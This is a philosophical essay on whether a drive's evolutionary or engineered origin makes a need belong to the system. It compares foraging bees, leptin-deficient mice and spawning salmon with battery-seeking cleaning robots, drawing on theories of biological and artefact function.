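# Evolved and Engineered Drives: Does the Origin of a Need Make It a System's Own?

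## Drives, needs and the dispute over insects and robots

Living things keep certain internal quantities, such as blood sugar, water and temperature, within limits, a process physiologists call homeostasis. Much of this happens inside the body without any outward behaviour, but a honeybee that runs low on sugar has to find more. To do that, she needs an internal state that registers the shortage and changes what she does next. Engineers build something similar into mobile robots. A cleaning robot measures its battery charge and, when the charge drops below a set level, stops cleaning and returns to its charging station. The bee may find no flowers, and the robot may get stuck under a sofa. It is natural to call both outcomes failures, which is a little odd because we would not say that a stone had failed if it stopped halfway down a hill.

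Philosophers of biology have long asked why the bee and the robot have a standard to meet and the stone does not. This raises the narrower question of whether the standard belongs to the thing that has to meet it. An intuitive answer is that the bee's need for sugar is its own, while the robot's need for charge belongs to whoever built it.

### The exchange over insect experience

The temptation is easiest to see in a dispute about consciousness. The philosopher Colin Klein and the neurobiologist Andrew Barron proposed that insects have subjective experience, by which they mean a basic awareness of the world without reflection on that awareness (Klein and Barron, 2016, *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*; Barron and Klein, 2016, *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*). Their argument relies on comparisons between brains.

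Klein and Barron's argument that insects have experiences starts from humans. Damage to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, can remove categories of experience, such as parts of vision, but Klein and Barron think it mostly spares the capacity to experience anything at all. Damage to the older structures underneath has far more profound effects. Those structures combine information about the surroundings, the animal's own movements and the condition of its body into a single model of the animal in space, which guides its choice of what to do. Insects have no cortex, but parts of the insect brain have a similar function. Klein and Barron conclude that if the type of processing is the same, insects must also have the capacity for experience, whatever they experience. Several commentators rejected the claim about humans and insisted that the cortex is essential for experience.

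In *Subjective experience in insects*, the biologist Shelley Adamo (2016) wrote that this definition is unusually liberal and that someone could use it to argue that some modern robots have subjective experiences. For example, a cleaning robot that maps a room, tracks its position, monitors its battery and balances cleaning against charging is combining information about its surroundings, movement and bodily condition to select an action. Adamo also doubted that insects would have evolved subjective experience, because the extra neurons would be a proportionately greater burden on a small brain than on a large one, which could weaken selection for the trait.

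In *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, Cruse and Schilling (2016) described reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged walking robot. They modelled it on how insects control their movements, and it selects actions, makes decisions, navigates and learns. It also uses an internal model of its own body to plan ahead and invent new solutions, something nobody has yet found in insects. They argued that reaCog ought to have subjective experience if Barron and Klein's account is right. They did not believe that it does, or at least saw no basis for inferring it, because nobody knows which neural activities produce experience.

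Cruse and Schilling then argued that bees and ants can find their way with fairly simple, decentralised circuits, and that there is no evidence that the insect brain puts everything together in one model. If so, the robot has the feature that Klein and Barron care about and the bee lacks it. This is awkward for Klein and Barron, but the model they describe includes the state of the body and its needs, and the commentary does not mention a battery or any other bodily need among the things that reaCog keeps track of. An engineer could easily add a charge meter, but whether the robot would then have a need of its own or just one more input is roughly the point at issue.

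In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) answered the first nineteen commentaries together and remarked on robots only once. Adamo had wondered what a robot might gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron replied that it is straightforward to explain why pain, rather than only a withdrawal reflex, is adaptive, and pointed to crustaceans, which weigh a noxious stimulus against their other motivations. This is a reason to expect pain in animals, but it leaves open whether a robot that made the same trade-offs would feel anything, so it does not answer the objection that the definition includes robots.

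Klein and Barron come closer elsewhere in the same reply, where they insist that the functions to which a theory of experience appeals should have fairly close ties to specific biological problems and to the way evolution solved them. They might mean that evolutionary history is a guide to finding the right function, in which case a robot could have that function without that history. Or they might mean that the history is part of what makes the function what it is, in which case a robot could not have it however well it copied the bee. The reply does not settle which they meant.

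Klein and Barron's later work favours treating history as a guide. In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), they propose that experience depends on a mechanism that converts sensory input, the state of the body and stored knowledge of values into a common framework, then estimates the worth of each available action. They think it unlikely that room-cleaning robots have such a mechanism. Both the robot and the bee can be said to move, locate themselves and map the world, but Klein and Barron care whether they solve these problems in a similar way. They call it an open empirical question whether any non-biological system does. Their popular article about the same research, *Are animals and AI conscious?*, reports the verdict that no existing AI system is conscious, and adds that nothing prevents a system with a very different architecture from becoming so. Their distinction between the bee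 and the cleaning robot therefore depends on mechanism, and would hold whatever the robot's origin.

Another way to draw the line is by the origin of the needs. An engineer decided that the robot should seek its charging station, because customers want clean floors, whereas nobody decided that bees should seek sugar. On this proposal, the insect's needs are its own and the robot's are its maker's, so a robot that integrated its needs as well as any bee would still lack needs of its own to integrate. Klein and Barron do not argue this, but it would explain why Adamo's robots look like such an embarrassing result. Philosophical theories of function also seem well suited to support it. Some trace the function of a trait to the effects for which natural selection favoured it, and others trace the function of a device to what its maker intended.

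### Drive, need, set point and norm

The proposal uses the word "need" as if its meaning were clear. Defining a few terms makes both sides of the comparison easier to assess.

A *drive* is an internal state that registers a deficit and pushes behaviour towards correcting it. In the robot this may amount to a voltage reading and a few lines of code. In insects, neuroscientists have traced part of the mechanism. Klein and Barron describe circuits in the mushroom bodies, the learning and memory centres of the insect brain, where chemical signals make food-related stimuli attractive only when the insect is short of food. Flies will not even learn about food unless they are hungry. Drives also occur in much simpler animals, such as the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Food cues lose their motivational value once the worm has eaten enough, and its drives inhibit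 one another. Klein and Barron doubt that the worm has the mechanism they associate with experience, because its drives run in parallel and are never combined in a common framework. If they are right, drives are much more widespread than feelings.

A *need* is a condition that must hold if a system is to reach or keep some end, whether or not the system registers it. A bee needs sugar to go on flying, and a robot needs charge to go on cleaning. The bee also needs flowers free of insecticides she cannot detect, and the robot needs grease in its wheel bearings, but no internal state tracks either condition. A drive can also occur without a need, as when a robot with a faulty gauge returns to its dock with a full battery. The definition ties every need to an end but does not specify whose end it is. A car needs petrol to get its driver to work, but few people would conclude that this end is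 the car's own.

A *set point* is the value of a regulated variable, such as blood sugar or battery charge, that a drive works to restore. A *norm* is a standard that a state or an action can meet or miss. Meeting a norm need not be good. For example, a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it meets the standard for landmines but harms that person.

### Drive as a distance

There is a standard way to put drives into mathematics. It comes from homeostatic reinforcement learning, which the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s. In ordinary reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and the programmer stipulates what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin derived the reward from the state of the body instead. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the present values of the regulated variables, and s₁, s₂ and so on their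 set points. The drive D is then the distance between the two:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters, which control how steeply the drive rises as the deviations grow. With both set to 2 the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose that the robot's charge is 40 units below its set point and its temperature is 30 units off, with both on a common scale. The drive is the square root of 40² + 30², or 50. The robot then docks and recharges fully while its temperature stays the same. The drive falls to 30, so the reward is 20. Had the temperature been at its set point from the start, the same recharge would have reduced the drive from 40 to 0, for a reward of 40. The reward for recharging therefore depends on the robot's other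 needs, which seems reasonable for a theory of motivation.

Keramati and Gutkin also showed that an agent which pursues this reward will keep its body near the set points, provided that it discounts the future. If a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ of its present value, the discounted total of all rewards comes to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the outset and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent cannot change D₀. The only way to make the total larger is to make the later drives smaller, and sooner counts for more than later.

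Every step of the argument also applies to the bee, with sugar in place of charge. The fit is rough, since a forager's problem is harder than the example suggests. As Klein and Barron describe it, she has to choose between nectar and pollen, keep track of the energy she uses, avoid predators and decide when to turn back, and she benefits from the trip only once she is home. They doubt that a simple weighted sum could reduce such different goods to one number. Keramati and Gutkin's formula also produces a single number, though not by a weighted sum when the exponents are 2, and a bee may well have no such number anywhere in her brain. A better model would be more complicated, but it would still contain set points or something that serves the same function.

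The trouble lies in the set points, which are parameters in the formula, like s₁. Suppose an engineer means to enter 90 for the robot's charge but types 10. The robot now runs its battery down to 10 and keeps it there, and by the formula it is doing perfectly, with a drive of zero. Anyone watching would call the robot faulty, but the fault is a mismatch between the number in the machine and the number that should have been there, and only the first appears in the formula. A bee with a mutation that left her content at a starvation level of sugar would raise the same difficulty.

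The formula also fits things that have no standard to meet. A marble in a bowl has a resting place at the bottom, and its distance from that place shrinks as it settles, so one could compute its reward. Yet nobody thinks the marble has fallen short when a crumb stops it partway. Unlike the robot and the bee, the marble contains no state that registers the distance, which is a good reason to deny that it has a drive. But this difference does not explain why the robot *should* reach the value it registers as its target. Something outside the equation has to make the parameter a standard, and the candidates are the bee's ancestry, the engineer's intentions, the system's own learning, or the way its parts now keep one another going.

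### Four questions about one deficit

When people ask whether a robot really needs its charge, they may be asking whether there is a norm the robot could fail to meet, whose norm it is, whether the robot benefits from meeting it, or whether the robot feels the deficit. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and much of the disagreement about insects and robots comes from switching between them.

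Hardly anyone denies that norms apply to both insects and robots. A customer who returns a robot because it cannot find its dock is right to consider it faulty. It is harder to say what grounds the norm, and the answer matters here mainly because it may determine whose norm it is.

Klein and Barron note that the value of a food to a foraging bee depends partly on her own hunger and partly on what her colony is short of. A well-fed bee that flies out for pollen because the colony lacks it is meeting a need that may not be her own. So even in bees, a need that nobody designed does not necessarily belong to the individual that acts on it.

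Whether a need is a system's own is a separate question from whether meeting it benefits the system. A system can benefit only if it has what philosophers call interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for it. Ownership and benefit often go together, but not always. A patient may be much healthier for meeting a target weight set by a doctor, and a mountaineer may die pursuing an ambition that is entirely her own. Recharging could therefore be good for a robot even if its maker chose its set points, and a bee's set points could push her towards things that are bad for her even if no one chose them.

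Klein, Barron, Adamo, Cruse and Schilling were arguing about feeling, which is the hardest of the four to make progress on. Klein and Barron class hunger with pain, thirst and breathlessness as sensations that prompt an animal to restore its own balance, and they find it obvious that insects feel pain in this basic sense. But a state can steer behaviour without being felt. Cruse and Schilling cite an experiment, first run by Fehrer and Raab in 1962, in which people learned to press a button when they saw a single square and to hold back when they saw two squares on either side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the pair for longer. Participants reported seeing only the pair but still pressed the button. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, makes the more general point that robots arguably have knowledge of their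 surroundings that lets them navigate, whereas subjective experience has no specific functional definition. The evidence on insects has not settled whether they have feelings. Chittka and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, list many suggestive findings, from cross-modal recognition of objects to something like episodic memory, but grant that none of them alone formally demonstrates consciousness.

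We can ask whether a need is a system's own without first settling whether the system has experiences. Klein and Barron think a pea plant is unlikely to have the mechanism they associate with experience, and most people would agree that it feels nothing. It is still natural to say that the plant's need for water is its own, even when a gardener also wants the peas. Whether anything can benefit the plant is more contested. Some philosophers hold that nothing can be good or bad for a thing without feelings, and therefore that the plant has no interests. Others think drought is literally bad for it.

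The proposal about the bee and the robot is primarily a claim about whose standard each of them has to meet. People who find it attractive usually also want it to imply that the bee gains something by feeding that the robot does not gain by charging. Whether a system evolved or was engineered may well bear on whose standard it has to meet, but it is much less clear why this should bear on whether the system is better off for meeting it.

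## What natural selection makes a drive for

The robot's standard is easier to trace than the bee's, because somebody meant the robot to reach its dock and nobody meant the bee to do anything. According to Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins asked in the 1970s how an object could be supposed to do something unless someone had made it for that purpose, and drew the seemingly natural conclusion that only artefacts have purposes in this sense. If he was right, the usual intuition about the bee and the robot is backwards, since only the robot has a standard to meet.

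The selected-effects theory is the leading reply. Its central idea is that a trait's past successes can play the part that the engineer's intention plays for the robot. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue against the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but they call it the most widely accepted of the theories that explain a function by its causal history.

### Wright's formula

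The theory grew out of a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function. Earlier philosophers thought a functional explanation should allow us to deduce that the part exists, but they could not deduce that animals have hearts from the need to circulate blood. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with dropping that demand and with insisting on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit.

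Applied to hunger, the formula implies that a bee's feeding circuits are there because they make her feed. But a forager on her first flight has found no flowers yet and may never find any, so her success at finding them cannot explain why she has the circuits. Wright denied that the formula was shorthand for a claim about what such circuits did in the past. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that this left it a mystery how one present fact could bring about another.

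### Copying, survival and competition

Millikan removed the mystery by writing the past into the definition. Roughly, an item has F as a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and exists partly because they did it. (A second clause, for things that other functional things produce, extends the definition to tools and machines.)

The bee meets the copying requirement because she builds her feeding circuits with genes inherited from her parents, who inherited theirs in turn. The lineage must also have survived partly because of the effect in question. Hunger led her ancestors to feed, and those that fed lived to reproduce, which is one reason such circuits exist today.

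Millikan points out in *Biofunctions* that this description isn't enough, because it also fits the stages of any cycle. Rain fills the lakes, the lakes evaporate into clouds, and the clouds bring more rain. Each shower exists partly because of what earlier showers did, yet we don't want to conclude that rain has a purpose. So she adds that the trait must have won out over actual competitors because of its effect. The bee's ancestry must have included insects whose hunger came too late, or not at all, and who left fewer descendants for that reason.

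The philosopher Karen Neander independently developed a similar theory that was tied more closely to genes. In her 1991 version, a part's function is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's help to its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring.

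The mention of relatives matters for our bee because foragers are workers, and workers hardly ever reproduce. Her ancestors were queens and drones, which do not forage, so her foraging cannot be a copy of anything they did. But a queen whose daughters foraged for nectar when hungry had a better-stocked hive and could raise more young. The daughters' behaviour contributed to the queen's fitness and helped spread the genes they shared with her. On Neander's version, the forager's drive therefore has a function, even though the benefit that explains it went to her ancestors rather than to earlier foragers.

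Neander and Millikan also disagreed about what such a definition is for. Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing of natural selection, so "function" could hardly mean an effect that selection favoured. Neander defended the theory as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by the word, which need not be what Harvey meant. Millikan, who had no interest in analysing anyone's concept, compared her definition to the discovery that water is H₂O, which identifies what water has always been, whatever people believed about it.

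More recent versions of the theory no longer mention genes. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes one by the philosopher Marc Artiga with four conditions: offspring tend to resemble their parents, individuals differ in whether they have a trait with the relevant effect, those that have it reproduce more, and the effect is part of the reason they do. These are close to the textbook conditions for natural selection, which is a strength of the theory because natural selection is already widely accepted, but the resemblance also causes problems.

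### From the first meal to the next generation

Millikan thinks that hunger never has just one function. A trait usually has a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next. Hunger gets a bee to start feeding. Feeding restores her blood sugar, the sugar keeps her flying, her flights stock the hive, and a well-stocked hive raises new queens and drones. This series can stop at any step. For example, if a bee fills up on a sweet liquid with no food value, her hunger has performed its first function but none of the later ones.

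This gives us a reason, which the mathematics of drives could not, to call the mutant bee defective when she is content at a starvation level of sugar. Her ancestors passed on circuits of this type because the circuits kept them fed, and hers cannot do that. The theory doesn't give an exact value for the correct set point, because her ancestors presumably varied and selection would have tolerated a range of values. But a set point that lets her starve without noticing is well outside any range that could have kept her ancestors alive.

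### How a drive can malfunction

Failures of this kind are Millikan's main reason for defining a thing's function by its history. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. If a thing's function were just something it can do, pumping would not be the function of a heart that cannot pump, so its inability to pump would not be a failure.

Millikan argues that a diseased heart doesn't get its function of pumping from the fact that most hearts pump, because some traits fail most of the time. The typical mating display may well attract no mate, but it is still a mating display. Defining a trait's function as what it does under normal conditions doesn't help either, until someone explains what makes conditions normal. They can't be the conditions that members of the species are usually in. Millikan imagines that we toss every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space.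 Average conditions for mice would then be a vacuum, but nobody would conclude that Amos ought to do whatever mice do in a vacuum. The relevant conditions are those in which ancestral mice lived when their traits helped them survive.

Millikan also distinguishes two ways an item can fail to perform its function. It may be malformed, like a deaf ear, or it may be well formed but lack the circumstances in which its ancestors succeeded. When a bee finds no flowers in a drought, her hunger fails to do one of the things it is for, even though nothing is wrong with her.

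Laboratory mice show the difference between a drive and a need more precisely than bees do. Fat cells release the hormone leptin into the blood. When fat stores shrink, leptin falls, and the brain responds by increasing appetite and saving energy. Mice with two copies of the *obese* mutation make no working leptin, so they eat as if they were starving and can reach about three times the normal weight. Like the robot with the faulty gauge, they have a drive without the matching need.

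Halaas, Gajiwala, Maffei and colleagues (1995), in *Weight-reducing effects of the plasma protein encoded by the obese gene*, gave daily leptin injections to mice with a mutation in the obese gene. Within two weeks the mice had lost 30 per cent of their body weight. They ate less and used more energy. The same treatment had no effect on mice with a different mutation, now known to damage the receptor that detects leptin. Normal mice given leptin twice a day lost 12 per cent of their weight, and their body fat fell from 12.2 to 0.7 per cent.

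Each group ate the wrong amount at some point, but according to the theory, the fault was in a different place each time. The brains of the *obese* mice responded properly once leptin arrived, so their feeding circuits were normal and had been failing because of a defect in the fat cells. In the mice with damaged receptors, the circuits were malformed. In the normal mice, nothing was malformed. Their circuits evolved where a high level of leptin meant plenty of fat, and the experimenters broke that connection, so a healthy drive let the animals become dangerously lean. Measuring only how far each mouse was from a sensible weight would miss these differences.

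The experiment shows how the mechanism works today. Concluding that natural selection favoured leptin for matching appetite to fat stores requires a further inference, but a small one here. *Obese* mice are usually sterile, so it is hard to see how such a mutation could have spread in the wild.

### How recent must the selection be?

Selection for a trait can also stop. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, use the human appendix as an example. It evolved because it housed bacteria that broke down cellulose for our distant ancestors, but we no longer need it to do this. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, the appendix still has the function of helping to digest cellulose, and every human appendix fails to perform it. Most people would prefer to say that the appendix has lost that function.

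Godfrey-Smith therefore limits functions to the effects that explain why selection has maintained a trait *recently*. This also makes sense of biologists' habit of treating how a trait evolved and what its function is as separate questions. On Wright's formula they should be the same question, but on Godfrey-Smith's version the first is about how the trait became established and the second is about what has kept it in place since, so the answers may differ.

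Keepers might feed a line of honeybees so much syrup, over so many generations, that it no longer mattered whether a hungry worker foraged. The change implies that foraging would eventually stop being a function of her hunger. Even if her circuits were identical to a wild bee's and pushed her towards flowers just as hard, she would no longer be failing at anything when she came home with nothing. Whether she fell short would depend on what had been happening to other bees. I doubt this refutes the theory, but it makes the bee's standard look less like a fact about the bee.

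Schwartz raises a more technical worry in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Selection requires variation, and a useful trait may not have varied recently. If everyone in the population had the same feeding circuits, there would have been no recent selection for them, and the circuits would lose their function because they had been so successful. Schwartz proposes requiring continued usefulness instead of recent selection. Buller goes further and prefers a weak form of the theory, in which a trait's effect must have helped ancestors reproduce but need not have beaten any alternative.

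For hunger, the worry may be mostly theoretical. The *obese* mutation arose spontaneously in a laboratory colony in 1949, and affected mice leave almost no descendants. Mutations that damage hunger presumably arise in wild animals too, and selection removes them. Less essential traits may go long periods without any such challenge, and for these the weaker versions look more plausible. But those versions drop the competition requirement, which Millikan added to avoid giving rain a purpose, so anyone who adopts them needs another way to rule that out.

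### What is "proper" about a proper function?

Millikan coined the term "proper function", using "proper" in its older sense of "one's own", from the Latin *proprius*, which is also the root of "property". The term seems to offer a way to distinguish the bee from the robot, because if natural selection gives a trait a function of its own, a bee's evolved needs should be her own too.

A feeding circuit's function belongs to the circuit, in the sense that it comes from the history of the circuit's lineage. On Cummins's rival account, a function depends instead on which capacity of a system an investigator wants to explain. But the fact that the circuit has its own function doesn't show that the need for sugar belongs to the animal. The circuits that send a well-fed bee out to collect pollen for her colony also have proper functions, but the need they serve may not be hers.

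Another, simpler reason not to rely much on the word is that Millikan says screwdrivers have proper functions just as kidneys do. If a screwdriver can have a function of its own in this sense, so can the robot's battery gauge. Defenders of the intuition about bees and robots would need a stricter sense of "own" than the one in the definition.

Millikan warns that proper functions are normative only in the thin sense that also applies to landmines, a point readers often overlook. For her, a norm is any measure from which things can depart. Someone who looks at the evening sky and says it ought to be sunny tomorrow is using a norm, but the weather does nothing wrong if it rains. The norms of proper functions are just as neutral, although proper functions are neither forecasts nor averages.

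### Hoses, sticks and crystals

The best reason to accept the complicated clauses that Millikan added to Wright's formula is that some things satisfy the original formula without having any function. Christopher Boorse's article *Wright on functions* (1976) describes a scientist whose apparatus has a hole in its gas hose. The scientist notices the leak but passes out from the gas before mending it. The hole is still there because it leaks gas, and the leak is a result of the hole being there. By Wright's formula, the function of the hole is to leak gas, which is absurd.

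The same thing can happen with no person involved. In Godfrey-Smith's version, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and would wash away if it did not. Mark Bedau, another philosopher, described a stick that drifts against a rock and creates a backwash. The backwash then holds the stick in place, where it keeps creating more backwash.

Millikan's definition excludes all of these cases because it requires copying. The hole is not a copy of earlier holes that survived by leaking, and the rock and the stick have no ancestors either. Godfrey-Smith accepts this reply but notes that Wright's formula could also cover an internal state that an animal recruits through learning because of what the state indicates about the world. Such a state has no lineage of earlier copies that did the same job, so anyone who requires copying must explain learned functions another way.

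Requiring copying and competition still lets in some things that seem to have no purpose. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, gives clay crystals as a counterexample. A crystal grows by adding layers, and the new layers can repeat the flaws in the old ones. When it breaks, the pieces may seed new crystals with the same flaws. If some patterns of flaws make crystals grow or break up faster than others, those patterns will become more common. The crystals then have heredity, variation and differential reproduction with a causal explanation, so they meet all of Artiga's conditions. Yet they could exist on a lifeless planet, where it seems wrong to say that anything has a purpose.

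Millikan's standard answer to invented counterexamples is that they do not test a theoretical definition. For example, a fictional liquid that looks and tastes like water does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. This answer is reasonable for fantasies but less convincing here. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith seriously proposed that life on Earth began with clay crystals that copied their flaws, and even if he was wrong, such crystals are not obviously impossible.

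Bedau thinks that explaining purpose by selection leaves out value. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, he considers a marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl. The marble by itself has no goal. But if an animal had a marble and a bowl as its organ of balance, the rolling would have a purpose because it would do the animal some good, even though the marble would roll exactly as before. Bedau requires that the beneficiary have interests that do not depend on what anyone else wants from it. He thinks a plant meets this condition and the whirlpool in a draining bath does not, even though both need a steady supply of water to keep going.

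I find the examples persuasive, but we wanted natural selection to explain why the bee has a standard of her own, and Bedau's view requires us to know beforehand that she can be better or worse off. He admits that explaining why plants can be and whirlpools cannot would take a theory of value. Capraru suggests a smaller addition, a clause that requires a functional effect to contribute to a goal. This might exclude the crystals too, provided we can explain why a bee has goals and a crystal does not.

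A defender of the theory could instead accept that the crystals have functions. If norms in Millikan's sense do not imply that anything is good, then a crystal too solid to break up and seed others has merely departed from the pattern that explains why there are crystals like it. I think this is the better reply, but it means that very little is required to have evolved norms. Moosavi reports in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that the philosopher Sune Holm used the crystals against Gary Varner, who had argued that living things differ from machines in having functions that come from natural selection. If such functions were enough for having interests, the crystals would have interests too.

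### Drives that kill

Even in animals, what selection favoured and what does the individual good are different things. They can come apart in either direction.

Godfrey-Smith uses the biologist Richard Levins's work on fruit flies to describe a benefit that is not a function. Warmth speeds up a fly's development and makes the adult smaller. Small flies dry out more easily, so flies need larger bodies where the air is dry. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the flies grow larger in the cooler, drier places, where they need the size. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism makes flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith argues that although the Middle Eastern flies benefit from the adjustment in body size, it is not a function of their metabolism, because it follows inevitably from their chemistry and does not explain why they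 have that metabolism.

Pacific salmon are the reverse case. A sockeye salmon feeds at sea for a few years, then swims back up the river where it hatched. It stops eating, lives on its reserves during the journey, spawns, and dies within weeks. Natural selection favoured this because fish that spent everything on one spawning left more descendants than fish that held something back. The urge to spawn may not be a drive in the strict sense, since it is hard to say what deficit it corrects, but hunger certainly is one, and the salmon's stays off while it starves. Although a bee in that condition would be defective, the salmon is working exactly as its ancestors did. Selection has also favoured a self-destructive trait in honeybees. A worker that stings a mammal usually tears her own body open and dies, but her sting protects the colony.

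One could still argue that spawning is good for the salmon. According to Moosavi, the philosopher John Basl holds that something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and that these ends are whatever individual-level selection favoured in its ancestors. Salmon may well have feelings, which would give them further interests, but the part of their good that depends on these ends would clearly include spawning. It would not include living on afterwards, because selection never favoured sockeye that did so.

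In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported an experiment in which he castrated kokanee, a form of sockeye that spends its whole life in fresh water, before they matured. Kokanee normally spawn and die at about four years old, but some of the castrated fish lived to about eight. If a salmon's life could go well only by serving selected ends, Robertson took away what these fish were for, and the extra years had no value for them. Anyone who thinks those years might have been worth something to the fish is relying on a standard of benefit that natural selection did not supply.

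## What a designer makes a drive for

An engineer wanted the robot to get back to its charging station before the battery ran out, and wrote a routine to take it there. Perhaps that is enough to give the robot a standard it can meet or fail to meet, even though it has no ancestors that fed when they were hungry and lived to reproduce.

Neander's theory of biological function rests entirely on natural selection. For artefacts, however, she held that a device has a function as soon as its designer believes or hopes that it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry. On this view, someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function, even if no heel has ever driven a nail before.

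### Intentions and use plans

A designer's hope is a weak basis for a standard. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin holds that an artefact's function depends on someone's beliefs and desires, even if the beliefs are false or the desires irrational. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, points out that the object's physical capacities then play no role. An engineer who believed that a brick could find a charging station, and wanted it to, could give it that function.

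Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, ask for more. They tie functions to *use plans*, which are series of considered actions that people take to reach a goal by handling objects. Making coffee with a percolator is one example. The plan for a cleaning robot might be to stand the dock against a wall, clear the floor and press the start button. On their theory, a person can justifiably ascribe docking to the routine as its function if she meets four conditions:

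- She believes that the routine can bring the robot to its dock.
- She believes that the plan leads to clean floors partly because the routine can do this.
- She can justify both beliefs, for instance from test results.
- She has passed the plan and these beliefs on to other people, or has received them from the designer.

These conditions exclude the brick, because nobody could justifiably believe that it finds charging stations. They also distinguish docking from the routine's other effects, such as bumping into chair legs.

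A self-charging robot fits the idea of a use plan awkwardly, because its charging routine is meant to leave the owner with nothing to do. In *Function and forethought in design*, Bamford (2021) objects more generally that a device may be intended for users who cannot follow a plan, such as babies or people fleeing a fire in a panic. Bamford also argues that a use plan is already part of the designer's answer to a problem. The problem itself is set out in the *brief*, which lists the requirements and the conditions under which the device has to meet them. The brief for our robot might be to get back to the dock before the battery dies, from anywhere on the same floor of a furnished home. A robot that gets stuck under a sofa fails to meet that brief, since furnished homes usually have sofas, but one that sinks in a garden pond does not, since the brief covers only indoor use.

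On any of these versions, giving a thing a function differs from reporting that it has one. Kroes, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, calls the first *assigning* a function and the second *ascribing* it. A violinist who decides to use a cushion as a shoulder rest assigns it that function. If she tells a friend that the object in her violin case is a shoulder rest, she ascribes the function, and she may be wrong. Similarly, the engineer assigns docking to the routine, while a repairer who opens up the robot years later can only work out what the code is for and may get it wrong.

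Biologists can only ascribe a purpose to a bee's hunger. A biologist who says it is for something other than feeding is mistaken, and saying so doesn't change what the hunger is for.

Assigning a function to an object doesn't always give it that function, though. Kroes considers someone who tries and fails to staple papers with a telephone. We would not conclude that the telephone is a defective stapler, but we do call a television defective when a broken switch keeps it from coming on. Successful use isn't enough either, because a coin that turns a screw does not become a screwdriver. Kroes thinks that functions depend on both human intentions and physical structure, but admits that stating the exact conditions is a hard problem that remains unsolved.

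### Selection in the workshop

Some philosophers have tried to explain the robot and the bee in the same way, by finding a process of selection behind both. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits an early version to Goblot, a French philosopher of science who published two papers on the subject in 1899 and 1900. Goblot thought that all purpose involves choosing one possibility over others for its apparent advantage. In natural selection, the possibilities compete in the world, while an intelligent designer judges them in thought and builds only the best, which is quicker and uses fewer resources.

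Garson objects that this conflates two meanings of "advantage". Hunger actually kept the bee's ancestors alive. But when Samuel Henshall invented the twist corkscrew in 1795, no such corkscrew had ever opened a bottle. Henshall only expected that it would, and an expected advantage is not a kind of advantage. Garson concludes that we should stop looking for a single theory of biological and artefact functions.

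The objection is less decisive against designs that somebody has tested. A team might try a dozen docking routines in a furnished room and keep the one that most often reaches the dock. That routine is then in the finished robot because of what it did in the tests. The philosopher Françoise Longy makes this argument about prototype triggers for car airbags. Bamford replies that nobody would have reason to test a trigger unless it was already supposed to set off an airbag, and that the winner of the test may still lose out to one that is cheaper to install. Bamford seems right that the standard comes from outside the test. Testing can give a routine a track record, but the engineers need to know what counts as docking before they can count successes.

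Paul Griffiths, another philosopher of biology, looks for the selection later, when people copy the design. Bamford quotes his view that a device's intended use is its function only because the device's ability to fulfil that use makes it likely to be reproduced. But whether a device is copied often doesn't depend on whether it does what it was meant to do. Nobody meant the Sydney Opera House to be copied, and nineteenth-century penitentiaries multiplied although they didn't make their inmates penitent. According to Garson, even Griffiths did not think that one concept of function covers both organisms and artefacts.

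### Preston's objections

The philosopher Beth Preston is more sympathetic than most to explaining artefacts by their history. She accepts that a plate is for holding food because people have long reproduced plates for that use. But she thinks the biological theory cannot be applied to artefacts unchanged.

One obstacle to explaining an artifact's function by its past success is that people keep making some things that have never worked. A fertility talisman has no effect on fertility, so past success cannot explain why such talismans exist, yet it is hard to deny that they are for promoting fertility. Preston calls these *phantom functions*. Nothing like them occurs in biology, where hunger could not be for feeding if it had never led any animal to feed.

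Competition also matters less for artefacts. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, cites Preston among those who think an artefact's function depends on whether people copy it, not on whether it beat any rivals. In Artiga's example, an umbrella would still be for keeping off the rain if no other model had ever existed. People also constantly put artefacts to new uses. Plates serve as saucers for plant pots and as weights for pressing tofu, whereas an animal's parts rarely take on uses so far from what they evolved to do.

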